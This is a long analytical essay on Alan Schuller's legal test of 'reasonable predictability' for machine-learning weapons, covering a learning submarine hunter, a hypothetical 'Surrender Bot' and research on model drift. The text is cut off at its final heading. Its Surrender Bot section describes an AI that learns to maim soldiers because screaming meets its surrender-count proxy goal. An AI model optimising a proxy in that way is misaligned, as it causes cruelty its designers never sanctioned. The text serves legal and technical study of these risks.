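# Alan L. Schuller on machine learning, self-modifying systems and lawful targeting

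## Who Schuller is and how he tests whether a weapon is lawful

Alan L. Schuller is an American military lawyer who has written on whether armed forces can lawfully use autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. He focuses on machine learning, in which a computer system learns its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some of these systems can keep learning after a military has fielded them, so their behaviour can change after engineers have tested them. Schuller thinks such a weapon can be lawful, provided that humans can reasonably predict, before they use it, that it will comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought. He does not think a human has to approve each attack.

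Schuller served as an artillery officer in the US Marine Corps before he became a judge advocate, or military lawyer. According to the Georgetown Center on National Security and the Law's profile, *Alan Schuller*, he worked as a prosecutor, a defense counsel and a unit commander, and deployed three times as a legal adviser between 2010 and 2014, first to Afghanistan. As a lieutenant colonel he became associate director of the Stockton Center for the Study of International Law at the US Naval War College, where he researched autonomy in weapons. His latest known post, listed in the same profile, is international law attorney at the Missile Defense Agency, part of the US Department of Defense.

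Three of his texts matter most. "At the Crossroads of Control", published in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2017, makes the argument in full. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill*, a shorter post for the legal website Just Security, restates its core. Schuller wrote the post soon after the Stockton Center finished a year-long project that was under way in March 2016, so it probably dates from 2017. *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019) turns to the goals that designers give a weapon and whether they can state those goals in numbers. It opens with Schuller's own summary of the 2017 article, which the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua also discusses, with page references, in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020). The account of the 2017 argument below is based on that summary and Hua's discussion. Schuller gave an earlier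 sketch in a talk, in a personal capacity, at a meeting of experts in Switzerland, and summarised the talk for the International Committee of the Red Cross's report *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016).

### The rules a weapon has to satisfy

Schuller takes his rules from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and from customary law, which arises from the practice of states. He starts with military necessity, which allows a party to a war to attack what it must to defeat the enemy, unless another rule forbids it.

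The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. Commanders must find out whether a possible target is a combatant or a civilian, and must not attack civilians.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians who are not its target would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Nobody has fixed the point at which harm becomes excessive, and people can argue indefinitely about cases between the two extremes Schuller offers. At one extreme, he says, hardly any officer would defend bombing an orphanage to kill one soldier on its roof. At the other, an army that called off every attack in which a single civilian might die would lose.

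Precautions in attack are the steps that put distinction and proportionality into practice, such as verifying a target before striking it. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, but they only have to take precautions that are feasible in the circumstances. Hua cites a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and called the obligation "high but not absolute".

The ban on unnecessary suffering protects combatants. It outlaws weapons that by their nature cause such suffering, as well as the use of an otherwise lawful weapon with intent to cause it.

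In a legal review, a state checks before adopting a weapon whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Schuller says the reviewer asks whether the weapon is unlawful in itself and, if it is not, whether a commander could reasonably use it within the law. Both questions require predicting how the weapon will behave, which is easy for a simple weapon like a bayonet.

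### Frozen systems, learning systems and systems with goals of their own

How hard the forecast is for software depends partly on what the system can change about itself. Engineers can train a model, test it and then freeze it, so that the weapon learns nothing more once it is fielded. Or they can let the weapon keep adjusting its model from experience in use, which Schuller calls learning "in situ". One can also imagine a machine that replaces the goals its designers gave it.

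Freezing a model does not make it wholly predictable. Another speaker at the 2016 meeting, whose summary is also in the Red Cross report, explained that every autonomous system contains a model of the world it will act in, and that this model defines the system's "design space". An autopilot's model covers wind gusts in general, so any single gust falls within its design space. If a system meets a situation its model does not cover, nobody can predict its response, which may be good or bad. A frozen weapon can therefore still surprise its users on an unfamiliar battlefield. Freezing does ensure that the fielded model is the same one that was tested. A weapon that learns after fielding lacks even that assurance, since it may respond differently in its tenth week to a signal it met in its first.

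Using machine learning to build a weapon does not make it self-modifying; that depends on what its designers permit the software to do. Writers on the subject often conflate the two. Hua describes learning weapons as "constantly" learning and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Self-play is a training method, and a military could train a weapon by similar means, stop the process, and field the result as a frozen system. Schuller's scheme allows for this because he treats learning in situ as something the software may or may not have authority to do.

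In the 2019 article, Schuller concedes that modern AI is less predictable than older weapons and that people may be unable to reconstruct afterwards why it acted as it did, but he calls these problems "quite different" from a machine's having the free will to redefine its goals. His test is for weapons that pursue assigned goals in ways that may be hard to foresee. When a learning weapon behaves unexpectedly, humans still set its goal and gave it latitude in pursuing that goal, so the question is whether they could foresee how it would use that latitude. If the machine had replaced the goal, there would be no human purpose left to measure its conduct against.

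### Why an unpredictable weapon breaks the law

Schuller's argument for the test starts from the claim that machines follow their programming and do not decide anything in the human sense. He writes that an AI system cares no more about reaching its goal than a sewing machine cares about the clothes. A bayonet carries out a soldier's decision most directly. A torpedo or cruise missile does so at a distance, but it is still easy to trace the death to a person who chose it. When an unmanned submarine hunts warships for weeks without human contact, the link to a human decision is much less direct, but in Schuller's view humans are still the only decision-makers.

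Schuller holds that humans must decide whom to kill in an armed conflict, because that choice raises the question of whether the killing is lawful, and judging lawfulness is by definition a human task. The 2019 summary of his theory therefore opens with the sentence "The decision to kill may never be functionally delegated to a computer."

Functional delegation is his own term and it looks odd at first, since nobody can delegate a decision to a thing that is incapable of making one. The answer comes in the Just Security post. Functional delegation does not mean that the machine has taken the decision over. It means that humans have given up their duty to decide who dies, by building a weapon whose killing they cannot predict. The decision has not moved anywhere; nobody has made it. (In the 2016 talk Schuller was looser and spoke of predicting "what decision the system will make". The later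 wording fits his premise better.)

In the talk, Schuller asks whether, when no human was watching a weapon kill, one can reasonably trace the machine's actions back to a person's decision to attack that target, or that class of target. If a commander gives a weapon a narrowly defined target and it destroys exactly that object, in the right place at the right time, the commander selected the target, whatever the machine did on the way. But if the commander could not have said in advance what sort of thing the weapon would strike, it is hard to see in what sense the commander chose it. Prediction matters because it allows a choice made beforehand to count as a choice of these particular effects. The 2017 article, as Schuller quotes it in the 2019 one, frames the question as "how confidently we can establish in advance" that a weapon will kill the people, or classes of people, that its users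 intend.

Schuller writes in the post that any weapon that is not reasonably predictable, even one with no computer in it, is already unlawful in itself because it would be indiscriminate. He states this in one sentence without arguing for it, but the connection to distinction is easy to see, since people who do not know what a weapon will hit can hardly be directing it only at military targets.

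Schuller gives two different accounts of what must be predictable. In the post, it is the weapon's effects, meaning the death and destruction it will inflict or the class of targets it will attack. In the talk, it is the weapon's compliance with IHL. A weapon that reliably fired on every moving vehicle, including ambulances, would have thoroughly predictable effects and still be unlawful, while one that reliably attacked only enemy tanks might be lawful even if nobody could say which tanks it would attack. The talk's version handles both cases correctly. Hua takes this version from the 2017 article and calls it the "reasonable predictability" test, which requires that users be able to reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL.

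### Combinations, not amounts

In a 2016 talk, Schuller called it futile to look for the point at which a machine has too much autonomy, as much of the debate on autonomous weapons has tried to do. More automation does not always create more legal problems. He said the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and engages targets without human intervention, identifies systems that deserve a careful look but not which of them are illegal.

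Schuller proposes examining each function that humans have handed over to the computer. To separate these functions, he uses the "OODA loop", a military model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Others ask whether the human is in, on or out of the loop, but Schuller asks which parts of it the computer now performs. Hua, citing the 2017 article, notes that machines have long done the observing without much legal controversy, but that handing over the discretionary judgments made in orienting and deciding weakens the causal link between a human's decision and the use of lethal force.

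By 2019 Schuller had divided what humans give a weapon system into capabilities and authorities. Capabilities are physical: the vehicle that carries the weapon, how long it can loiter, its sensors and its munitions. Authorities are what the software permits the system to do. They range from those of a traditional program that always gives the same output for the same input to those of a deep neural network (a many-layered model whose workings even its makers may not be able to explain) that is allowed to learn in the field. Schuller argues that the law forbids giving a system such extensive authorities and capabilities that humans cannot reasonably predict whether they can use it lawfully. Whether a system is forbidden depends on the exact combination of the two, so it cannot be determined by adding up how much of each the system has.

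Two hypothetical weapons, not taken from Schuller's work, illustrate the kind of case he has in mind. An aircraft that can stay up for a month but attacks only radars on a fixed list has great endurance and narrow authority. A short-range interceptor that keeps learning to recognise incoming rockets, but can fire only at objects in the air above its own base, has wide authority and little reach. Either might pass his test. If the aircraft could also revise its own criteria for identifying radars, over territory where civilians live, its behaviour would be much harder to predict, even though long endurance and continued learning were each tolerable in the original weapons.

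Hua finds several consequences of this in the closing pages of the 2017 article. One is that programming alone may provide lawful control. Humans can control a weapon through a communications link, which Schuller calls a "control tether", but also through carefully written software, including hard rules, the fixed limits that learning cannot change. They can also restrict the hardware, so that a system whose behaviour is somewhat uncertain can do little damage.

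Schuller also maintains that IHL does not require human input close in time to the attack, and this consequence of his approach has drawn more attention. His view conflicts with that of Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who argued in a 2016 briefing paper, discussed by Hua, that a human should make a legal judgment before each attack. The Just Security post gives two reasons for Schuller's view. First, the law does not treat anti-tank mines as indiscriminate in themselves, though they may lie in the ground for a long time before going off. Second, a commander facing a swarm of unmanned craft too numerous and erratic for people to track might lose the battle while approving shots one at a time.

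The swarm example shows that a rule of case-by-case approval would be burdensome, which is an argument about policy rather than about what the law now requires. The mine example does bear on the law, since it establishes that delay between the human act and the explosion is not unlawful in itself. It establishes less about learning weapons, because a mine stays where soldiers put it and its trigger does not change. Schuller seems aware of this. He adds that a mine that learned to identify military objectives more accurately might be more lawful than today's mines, then immediately returns to whether people can reasonably predict the class of targets. The mine example therefore answers one objection, but whether a learning weapon is lawful still depends on that test.

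The remaining consequence is a limit on how much of the weapon's behaviour must be predictable. Schuller sees great military advantage in advanced machine learning and does not want to forbid it wholesale, so in the talk he requires predictability only for behaviour that bears on compliance with IHL. Other parts of the weapon may learn freely, provided they do not combine with other features to bring about functional delegation after all. This condition matters even when the learning seems legally irrelevant. For example, an aircraft that learns to fly more economically can stay up longer and reach places where nobody planned for it to search.

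People also do not need to understand how the system reaches its results. Schuller says a weapon's effects matter much more in law than the process inside it. A neural network that no engineer can explain could therefore pass if testing gave good grounds for predicting what it would do.

### Why "reasonable"

Schuller's test requires reasonable predictability, and he argues against both a lower and a higher standard. In the 2016 talk, he said that a lower standard would encourage armed forces to shrug off their obligations and blame computers for violations. A higher one would be too demanding, because the programming is complex and the fog of the battlefield magnifies that complexity. According to Hua, the 2017 article calls near-certainty of compliance an "insurmountable goal" and adds that reasonableness is a benchmark states already know and accept, one long used to balance the competing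 interests within IHL.

Schuller's argument against a lower standard is stronger than his argument against a higher one. A commander who could field a weapon on a hunch and then plead malfunction would have no reason to find out how it behaves. Against the second argument, one could argue that if complexity makes near-certainty unattainable, armies should field simpler weapons rather than the law lowering its standard. Schuller's appeal to existing practice partly answers this objection, since the duty to take precautions in attack has never required more than is feasible, and an army that had to be sure of every shell would fire none. But this answer works only if a learning weapon's errors are comparable to those the law already tolerates, which has to be shown for each weapon. Hua accepts reasonable predictability as a minimum and would add a duty to do better where feasible.

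Schuller does not quantify "reasonable". In the 2019 article he places the ideal standard for a weapon somewhere between human performance and perfection, because the standards humans sometimes meet in war are widely thought too low for a machine. For now, policymakers and lawyers will have to decide together exactly where it should fall.

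## A submarine that keeps learning to recognise its targets

Schuller's two main examples of weapons that might be lawful are unmanned submarines. The first, in the Just Security post, hunts warships for weeks or even months without human contact. Its makers have also programmed it to learn on its own to identify potential targets more accurately. Schuller does not say whether it would be lawful.

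The second submarine, in the 2019 article, hunts other submarines during a war between states. Schuller explains how it would choose its targets and thinks it could reasonably apply the rule of distinction, but he describes only the first submarine as learning after fielding. Any conclusion about whether a submarine hunter could lawfully keep learning therefore has to combine the two examples, and is an inference from his work.

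### How the submarine hunter picks a target

The hunter intercepts signals, listens to the sounds a contact makes and tracks how it moves under water. Its software rules out sea life and friendly forces and turns the rest of the data into a percentage certainty that the contact is an enemy submarine. Humans set a cutoff beforehand, and the hunter attacks any contact that scores above it. Hard rules can still stop the attack. In Schuller's examples, they do so when the enemy submarine is in a harbour or an unidentified vessel is close to it.

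The rules are needed as well as the cutoff because certainty about the target does not satisfy every legal requirement. Even if the system correctly identifies an enemy submarine tied up in a harbour, a torpedo fired at it might kill dockworkers.

Schuller chose the deep sea because so few civilians are there. A contact is either an enemy submarine or not, and sensors can gather measurable evidence to help tell which. In a city, fighters mix with civilians, sometimes on purpose, and telling them apart depends on reading ambiguous behaviour. Schuller therefore thinks that in the deep sea the system is less likely to make a mistake, and that any mistake is less likely to kill a civilian.

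The philosophers Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves*, largely agree. Few civilian submarines have the tonnage or the sound of a military one, and those few work mainly around oil rigs and undersea cables. But they list four kinds of ship that would still be hard for a machine to judge: neutral warships, ships that have surrendered, ships too damaged to fight, and merchant ships that may be carrying troops. Neutral warships are a problem even for Schuller's hunter, because two navies may operate the same class of submarine and only one may be at war. The other three matter more for the Just Security vessel, whose targets are "hostile warships" and so presumably include ships on the surface. The argument that the deep sea is empty would not apply there, because the vessel would share the water with ferries, trawlers and tankers.

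Schuller considers the objection that a human should be on board, or at least in contact, to override the system's mistakes. He answers that the disadvantages would be too great. People are noisy, need air, cannot survive at great depth and have to resupply. An uncrewed vessel that never transmits is quieter still, and if it is lost, the navy loses only money and military usefulness. These are good reasons for a navy to want such a submarine, but they do not show that an override would be useless.

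Sparrow and Lucas offer a better reason to doubt the override. A submarine that asked for human approval only in risky cases would first have to recognise which cases were risky, and that may be no easier than identifying the target. They also argue that more precautions are feasible when nobody on board can die, so an unmanned submarine might have to drop sensor buoys, switch on active sonar or even surface for a better look. Removing the crew may therefore raise the standard of care that the vessel has to meet, although, as they acknowledge, friendly forces may be relying on the submarine, so its loss could still lead to deaths.

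### Counting wrong attacks

A cutoff's effect depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of non-target contacts that score above the cutoff. Multiplying that rate by the number of non-target contacts the submarine meets gives the expected number of wrong attacks. In the invented example below, a submarine meets 100 non-target contacts a week.

| Invented patrol | False-alarm rate | Non-target contacts | Expected wrong attacks |
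|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks, model performs as tested | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Ten weeks, learning has made the model worse | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| One week, same worse model | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Ten weeks, learning has made the model better | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 |

An expected figure is an average over many patrols. If errors were independent, a patrol with an expected figure of 1 would have about a 63% chance of at least one wrong attack. In practice errors would tend to cluster, because a model that mistakes a trawler's engine for a submarine will probably do so again when the same trawler comes back.

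Schuller's case for the deep sea depends partly on the figures in the third column. A submarine meets few non-target contacts in empty water, so a mediocre false-alarm rate does less harm there. If the same submarine entered a busy strait and met 1,000 such contacts a week, the expected number of wrong attacks would rise tenfold with no change in the software.

The law sets no limit on how many expected errors are acceptable, and some errors are worse than others. A torpedo that sinks a ferry does more harm than one that hits a whale. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues would weigh both the likelihood of harm and its severity. Under certain conditions, they would consider accepting even a highly unpredictable system if its actual impact were negligible.

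A cutoff of 99% means a false-alarm rate of one wrong attack in a hundred only if the score is a true probability, so that 99 of every 100 contacts scored at 99% really are enemy submarines. Engineers call such a system calibrated, and they have to test for this property.

Calibration also depends on how common real targets are. Suppose the submarine in the second row of the table also meets ten enemy submarines and attacks nine of them. It has judged 99% of the non-targets correctly, yet ten of its nineteen attacks are wrong. In a part of the ocean full of enemy submarines, most of the same model's attacks would be right. A change in the mix of contacts can therefore make the model's confidence scores unreliable even when the software stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, works through a case in which accuracy falls only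 modestly, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy grows from 1 to 15 percentage points. The model in that example becomes too cautious, which in a submarine would mean missed targets, while overconfidence would mean wrong attacks.

### Whether learning helps

Learning can also make a weapon better. Schuller gives the example of a land mine that "somehow" learns to identify military objectives more accurately. An ordinary anti-tank mine may go off under any vehicle that is heavy enough, whether a tank or a loaded farm truck. The learning mine would be more lawful because it identifies targets more accurately, and learning is only a means to that.

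The "somehow" skips over a real difficulty, because a learning system needs feedback on its errors. A mine that doesn't explode when a truck drives over it gets no information about what the truck was, and a mine that does explode is destroyed and can't use what it learned. A submarine survives its own attacks, but if it is out of communication for weeks, nobody can tell it which of its contacts it identified correctly.

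There is still a good reason to let the submarine keep learning, because frozen models also do badly in unfamiliar conditions. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, studied software that classifies ships by their underwater sound. Researchers often test such software on recordings of the same individual ships it trained on. In two well-known datasets, this practice raised measured accuracy by between 10 and 48 percentage points compared with tests on ships that were not in the training data. On the study's own larger dataset, the best model put 66.5% of recordings from new ships and new days into the right one of five categories. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) also describes double-digit drops in accuracy when the distance to the sensor or the shape of the seabed changes. These studies used public recordings, mostly of commercial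 ships, so they are a poor guide to how accurate a navy's system would be, but they show that a system can be much less accurate outside the conditions it was tested in.

Test-time adaptation methods let a model adjust itself to new conditions without human help. In a common version, the model treats its own answers as correct and trains on them. This can work well while most of the answers are right, but when they are wrong, the model trains on its errors and becomes more likely to repeat them.

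Recent results on whether this happens are mixed. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) ran several methods on image tests that repeated the usual sequence twenty times, and the methods became less accurate as the sequence grew longer. A popular safeguard, in which a slowly changing copy of the model supplies the answers to train on, only delayed the effects of accumulating errors. This is a problem for a legal reviewer because a system could do well in a short trial and deteriorate only on a long patrol. The paper also found that a copy that changed less stayed more accurate over time, although one that changed more could do better at first.

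*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no such decline. It ran three methods on a long stream of distorted images without resetting the models, and none of them collapsed. One improved from 74.4% to 76.4% when a type of distortion appeared a second time, and another, EATA, held steady. Yet in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), EATA collapsed in four of eight runs when it adapted quickly to a stream whose mix of categories was uneven and kept changing. It did not collapse in any of three runs with gentler settings, and the paper's proposed correction prevented collapse in the fast runs.

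The two studies used different image sets, so the comparison is loose, but the unfavourable conditions in the second resemble those of a patrol. A submarine may hear little but fishing boats for a week, then cross a shipping lane, then hear almost nothing. The research shows that the same learning method can be stable in one setting and fail in another, so a navy would have to test its system on streams of contacts like those it expects to meet. None of this research involved a weapon, and it cannot show that a learning submarine would get worse.

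A model that learns about new waters may lose what it learned about old ones. *Incremental learning for audio classification with Hebbian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, as a default weakness of deep learning, in which new data overwrite the patterns the model learned before. A submarine that had adapted to the trawlers of one sea might no longer recognise the research vessels of another.

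People on shore might not notice if the submarine got worse at recognising targets. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which is about the filters that screen requests to chatbots, points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no sign of it until someone supplies the correct answers. That may take days or weeks for a chatbot filter, but a submarine under orders to stay silent may have to wait until the end of its patrol.

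The cutoff can become unreliable before the model does. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that when language models were repeatedly retrained on new tasks, the reliability of their confidence fell faster than their accuracy. Its remedy was to keep a stock of examples with known answers and use it to set a new threshold for each updated model. Similarly, a 95% cutoff approved for the model that left port on the submarine may let through far more false alarms once that model has changed.

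### Limits on learning, place, time and mission

Schuller states only some of the limits that his submarines seem to need. He gives the hunter the two hard rules and a cutoff set by humans, and in the Just Security post he calls for technical methods of limiting what autonomous weapons can do and are authorised to do. He allows freedom for learning that does not bear on IHL, which might include learning to run the engine more quietly. That freedom plainly does not cover learning to recognise targets, because this changes the behaviour that humans have to predict.

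It follows, though Schuller does not say so, that learning should not be able to change the cutoff, and that somebody should recheck the cutoff whenever the model changes. A submarine could do part of this check on its own by carrying recordings of known vessels, running each revised model on them, and returning to the previous version if false alarms increased. This test would miss errors specific to waters where nobody had made recordings, which is where the submarine has most to learn.

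Learning can also undermine the hard rules. The harbour rule depends on charts and positions, which learning need not affect. But the rule about unidentified vessels works only if the software flags the vessels it cannot identify. If learning has made the model overconfident, it may label a nearby fishing boat as a known military type, and the rule will not apply even though nobody has changed it.

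A stricter design, also not Schuller's, would let learning only prevent attacks. The submarine would keep the original, tested model and fire only if both it and the revised model scored a contact above the cutoff. It would then attack only contacts that the original model would have attacked anyway, so learning could not add wrong attacks on a given set of contacts. The original model could still do badly in unfamiliar waters, and the submarine would never learn to recognise an enemy that the original had missed. A navy might dislike these limits, but they would make the weapon much easier to predict.

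Schuller's reasons for preferring the deep sea fairly directly support limiting where the submarine can operate, although he does not propose such a limit. If the submarine is easier to use lawfully where there are few civilians, its software should keep it in those areas. Blanchard and colleagues include such electronic boundaries among the technical safeguards for autonomous weapons, along with limits on how long the weapons operate.

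A time limit is harder to derive from his work. Schuller does not require human input near the moment of attack, so he cannot object to a long period without communication as such. Existing practice gives him some support. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, in use since 1979, is moored to the seabed, listens for enemy submarines and launches a torpedo at them without a human decision at the time. Sparrow and Lucas note that it has caused no great international outcry. They also note that international law forbids drifting mines that do not disarm themselves within an hour, but that rule is meant to protect shipping from drifting weapons. They suggest that a gap of days rather than hours between launch and attack might make a weapon seem insufficiently discriminating, since a ship can surrender or suffer crippling damage in the meantime. These points would all apply equally to a weapon that does not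 learn.

The argument for limiting unattended learning has to rest on how well humans can predict the model's behaviour. Before the patrol, they can base their predictions on tests of the model. Each change the submarine makes to the model weakens that basis, and nobody can renew it while the submarine is out of contact. Suppose that the false-alarm rate in the invented example climbs by a tenth of a percentage point a week, from 0.1% in the first week to 1% in the tenth, instead of jumping to 1% at once. The full patrol then produces 5.5 expected wrong attacks, of which only 1.5 fall in the first five weeks. If the submarine stops learning after the third week but stays at sea with the model it has at that point, the total is 2.7. A navy can therefore remove much of the added risk by limiting how long the submarine learns, without calling it home early.

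Weeks are a crude measure, however, because the amount a submarine changes its model may vary greatly from week to week. A limit on the number of changes would fit the problem better. Another option is to reset the model at intervals, and *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies when to do so. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies when to ask a human for the correct answer, which would help the model but break the submarine's silence. If long trials showed that a system improved steadily as it learned, stopping its learning early would cause more wrong attacks. The right limit therefore depends on the system, and the trials would have to last at least as long as the period of learning they were meant to justify.

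Schuller says that the hunter "might not ever leave port" except during an international armed conflict. He is describing how a navy would use it. The legal limit, again an inference, is that the submarine should hunt only the class of target for which its makers tested it, in the kind of war they had in mind. Learning might improve how it recognises that class but should not add new classes. Others have made such limits explicit. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes judging human control over a weapon by time, geography and discernment, and the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* discusses limits on targets, duration and area.

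The Just Security vessel, as Schuller describes it, has hardly any of these limits. It may operate for months, its targets probably include surface ships, and it changes how it recognises them without anyone checking the results. Without further restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably predict in its third month that it would comply with the law.

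## A combat robot that learns how to make soldiers surrender

Schuller's 2019 article also describes a harder case than the submarine hunter, an urban combat robot he calls "Surrender Bot". The robot enters enemy-held buildings first and carries a laser that can cut through body armour. The country that builds it wants to win while killing as few enemy soldiers as possible, since that should make reconciliation easier. Engineers train the robot in a laboratory to find which uses of the laser make soldiers surrender, and it keeps learning in battle. Its operators do not know beforehand whom it will shoot or where on the body the beam will strike.

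In Schuller's story, the robot works very well. Sometimes it cuts off a soldier's legs, and sometimes it kills instantly with a shot to the forehead. If it detects a leader, it usually kills that person first. Now and then it deliberately injures a soldier without killing him, because his screams make nearby fighters give up. It always obeys hard rules against attacking anyone who has surrendered or is wounded.

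One of those rules helps to produce the screaming. The robot may not fire again at a man its laser has hit, so he stays alive and in pain. The rule doesn't restrict the robot's purpose in firing the first shot.

Schuller leaves open whether Surrender Bot would be unlawful in itself. He focuses on the other half of the rule against unnecessary suffering, which forbids using a lawful weapon with intent to cause such suffering. Machines cannot form intent, so he looks at the people who design and deploy them. He also imagines a "Pain Bot", built to learn how to kill soldiers as slowly as possible, and considers it plainly illegal. Surrender Bot is harder to judge because its designers wanted surrenders with few deaths, which it achieved, and asked for nothing cruel.

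The robot does badly on Schuller's own test of reasonable predictability. Its operators may not need to know which soldiers it will attack, provided they can predict that it will attack only enemy fighters. But they also cannot predict where the beam will strike, which largely determines how much those fighters suffer. Schuller gives a different reason for describing the example as one where AI is "likely unable to comply with IHL", namely that its goals are subjective.

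### Goals stated in numbers

Schuller holds that, for the foreseeable future, designers will have to give AI its goals in numbers. His source is a January 2018 interview with machine-learning experts at OpenAI. "Do not kill more than five civilians" is such a goal, assuming the system can tell who is a civilian. Designers could only approximate "Do the right thing" with measurable proxy goals, because nobody can measure it directly.

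A number can also be a poor substitute for a legal rule. The machine can apply the five-civilian limit, but it could stay within that limit and still break the law, because killing four civilians to destroy one truck may be excessive. The limit would also rule out killing six to stop a major attack, which may not be excessive.

Schuller explains proxies by comparing two search engines owned by Alphabet. In his simplified account, a Google search succeeds if the user clicks on the first result, and a YouTube search succeeds if the user keeps clicking on videos. Both outcomes are easy to count. He then supposes that YouTube's managers want the site to show people what they "should" see. If someone types in a white supremacist slogan, the managers must decide whether to offer extremist videos or videos meant to change that person's mind, and then how to measure success. They could aim for fewer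 searches for the slogan, but a drop would not prove that there were fewer racists, because racists might have switched to other words.

Surrender Bot also works towards a substitute goal. Its country wants reconciliation, but nobody can measure that during a firefight, so the robot aims for surrenders and few deaths. A soldier who surrenders at once after watching a machine maim his friend would help the robot meet that goal, even though he may hate the other side for the rest of his life.

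### Why suffering is harder to quantify

Schuller treats distinction as a question of fact, whether in a city or in the deep sea, and better sensors would help answer it. They would help much less in judging whether suffering is unnecessary, because people who know all the facts can still disagree about that.

In his first example, a soldier bayonets an enemy, then twists her blade. She may lawfully keep attacking until he is dead, unless he surrenders or is clearly unable to fight on, though some would call the extra pain unnecessary because he is probably out of the fight already. In the second, gunners fire high explosive mixed with white phosphorus at a fuel depot. The explosive breaks open the tanks and the phosphorus lights the fuel, which destroys the depot much more efficiently than either would alone. The phosphorus also horribly burns nearby soldiers.

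Surrender Bot's designers would have to decide how much agony is as bad as a death. In an invented example, ten soldiers hold a building, and the robot can make nine of them surrender by either killing or maiming their leader. If the robot gets one point per surrender, killing the leader scores 9 − *d* and maiming him scores 9 − *s*, where *d* is the penalty for a death and *s* is the penalty for leaving a man in agony. If the designers leave suffering out, *s* is zero and the robot learns to maim. If they include it, the robot maims when *s* is smaller than *d* and kills when *s* is larger.

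The legal question is whether the suffering was necessary, so no fixed values would be enough. Schuller says that minor suffering can be unnecessary and massive suffering justified. Even a small burn was unnecessary if the nine would have come out after a shouted warning, but much worse injuries might be lawful if nothing milder would have worked. To apply the rule, the robot would have to estimate what would have happened if it had acted differently, and nobody can check that estimate afterwards.

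Schuller thinks suffering is arguably harder to quantify than proportionality, because there is no established benchmark against which to weigh it. His reason is not quite convincing, since military advantage could serve as a benchmark for both, and he himself says that limits on suffering would have to relate to military objectives. A clearer difference is that a commander can at least count expected civilian deaths, whereas pain has no agreed unit. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues, more hopefully than Schuller, that AI is likely to make the vaguer elements of distinction, proportionality and precautions more objective. Even if that is right, it does not help much with the suffering of enemy soldiers, which none of those rules is about.

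### Tight limits or broad discretion

Designers could try to avoid the problem by forbidding the worst injuries one at a time. A 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons would already bar the robot from using its laser to blind people. Schuller calls this limit "arguably arbitrary", and it does seem odd when the robot may burn through a man's skull. Programmers and lawyers would then have to decide whether to forbid injuries to kneecaps, genitals and everything else. Schuller calls this process "a nightmare", because people must assume that the robot may do anything they have not specifically ruled out.

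Designers could instead give the robot very little discretion. Schuller imagines one that may only kill instantly or wait. Nobody would have to define unnecessary suffering for it, but he thinks it would be hardly more useful than an older weapon. It would probably kill more people than a robot with other options, and if it waited whenever it was in doubt, the enemy could destroy it more easily. With broad discretion, the robot might learn to shoot the weapons out of soldiers' hands, which would be better than anything its designers had asked for, but it might also learn to slice small pieces off the soldiers or lobotomise them all.

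The dilemma is less severe than this suggests, because Schuller conflates two kinds of predictability. A learning robot is valuable partly because the enemy cannot predict what it will do. The law requires that the side using the robot can predict whether it will comply with the law, and in his 2016 talk Schuller asked for predictability only in behaviour that bears on compliance. A robot can meet that requirement and still be hard for the enemy to predict.

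Suppose the robot may do only five things: move, wait, shine a light, demand surrender over a loudspeaker, or fire a shot meant to kill instantly. Over ten steps, that gives 5¹⁰ sequences, or nearly ten million. The robot could learn which work best, and no defender could guess which was coming. None of the sequences includes deliberate maiming. Schuller acknowledges that designers could limit the robot in "countless ways", but he rejects tight limits after considering a robot with only two options.

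A short list of permitted actions still needs checking, because actions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. If the robot could also release smoke and block doors, it might learn to suffocate people by doing both. Hard rules can also conflict. Schuller suggests a rule that the robot must wound a soldier first and may kill him only if he then refuses to surrender. A robot that also had Surrender Bot's rule against attacking the wounded could never kill him, because he would already be wounded.

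A list also doesn't help the robot tell who has surrendered. Schuller assumes for the sake of argument that the robot can identify enemy fighters, but Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, treats recognising surrender as a hard problem for robots, beginning with perception. Surrender Bot needs to recognise surrender to score its own success and to determine when to stop. If it treats a man who has dropped his rifle in pain as surrendering, it will learn that causing pain works. If it doesn't detect that a man has surrendered, its hard rule will not protect him.

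Part of the dilemma remains. A robot restricted to listed actions will never discover that it could shoot at weapons if nobody put that on the list. One answer, which is not in Schuller's article, would be to let the robot explore freely in simulation, have people review what it finds, and add the acceptable actions to the list before fielding it. The robot could still learn in battle when to use each action, but it could not invent new ones there. An army would lose any useful actions the robot might have discovered in battle, which seems a fair exchange for knowing what it can do.

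### The boat that never finished the race

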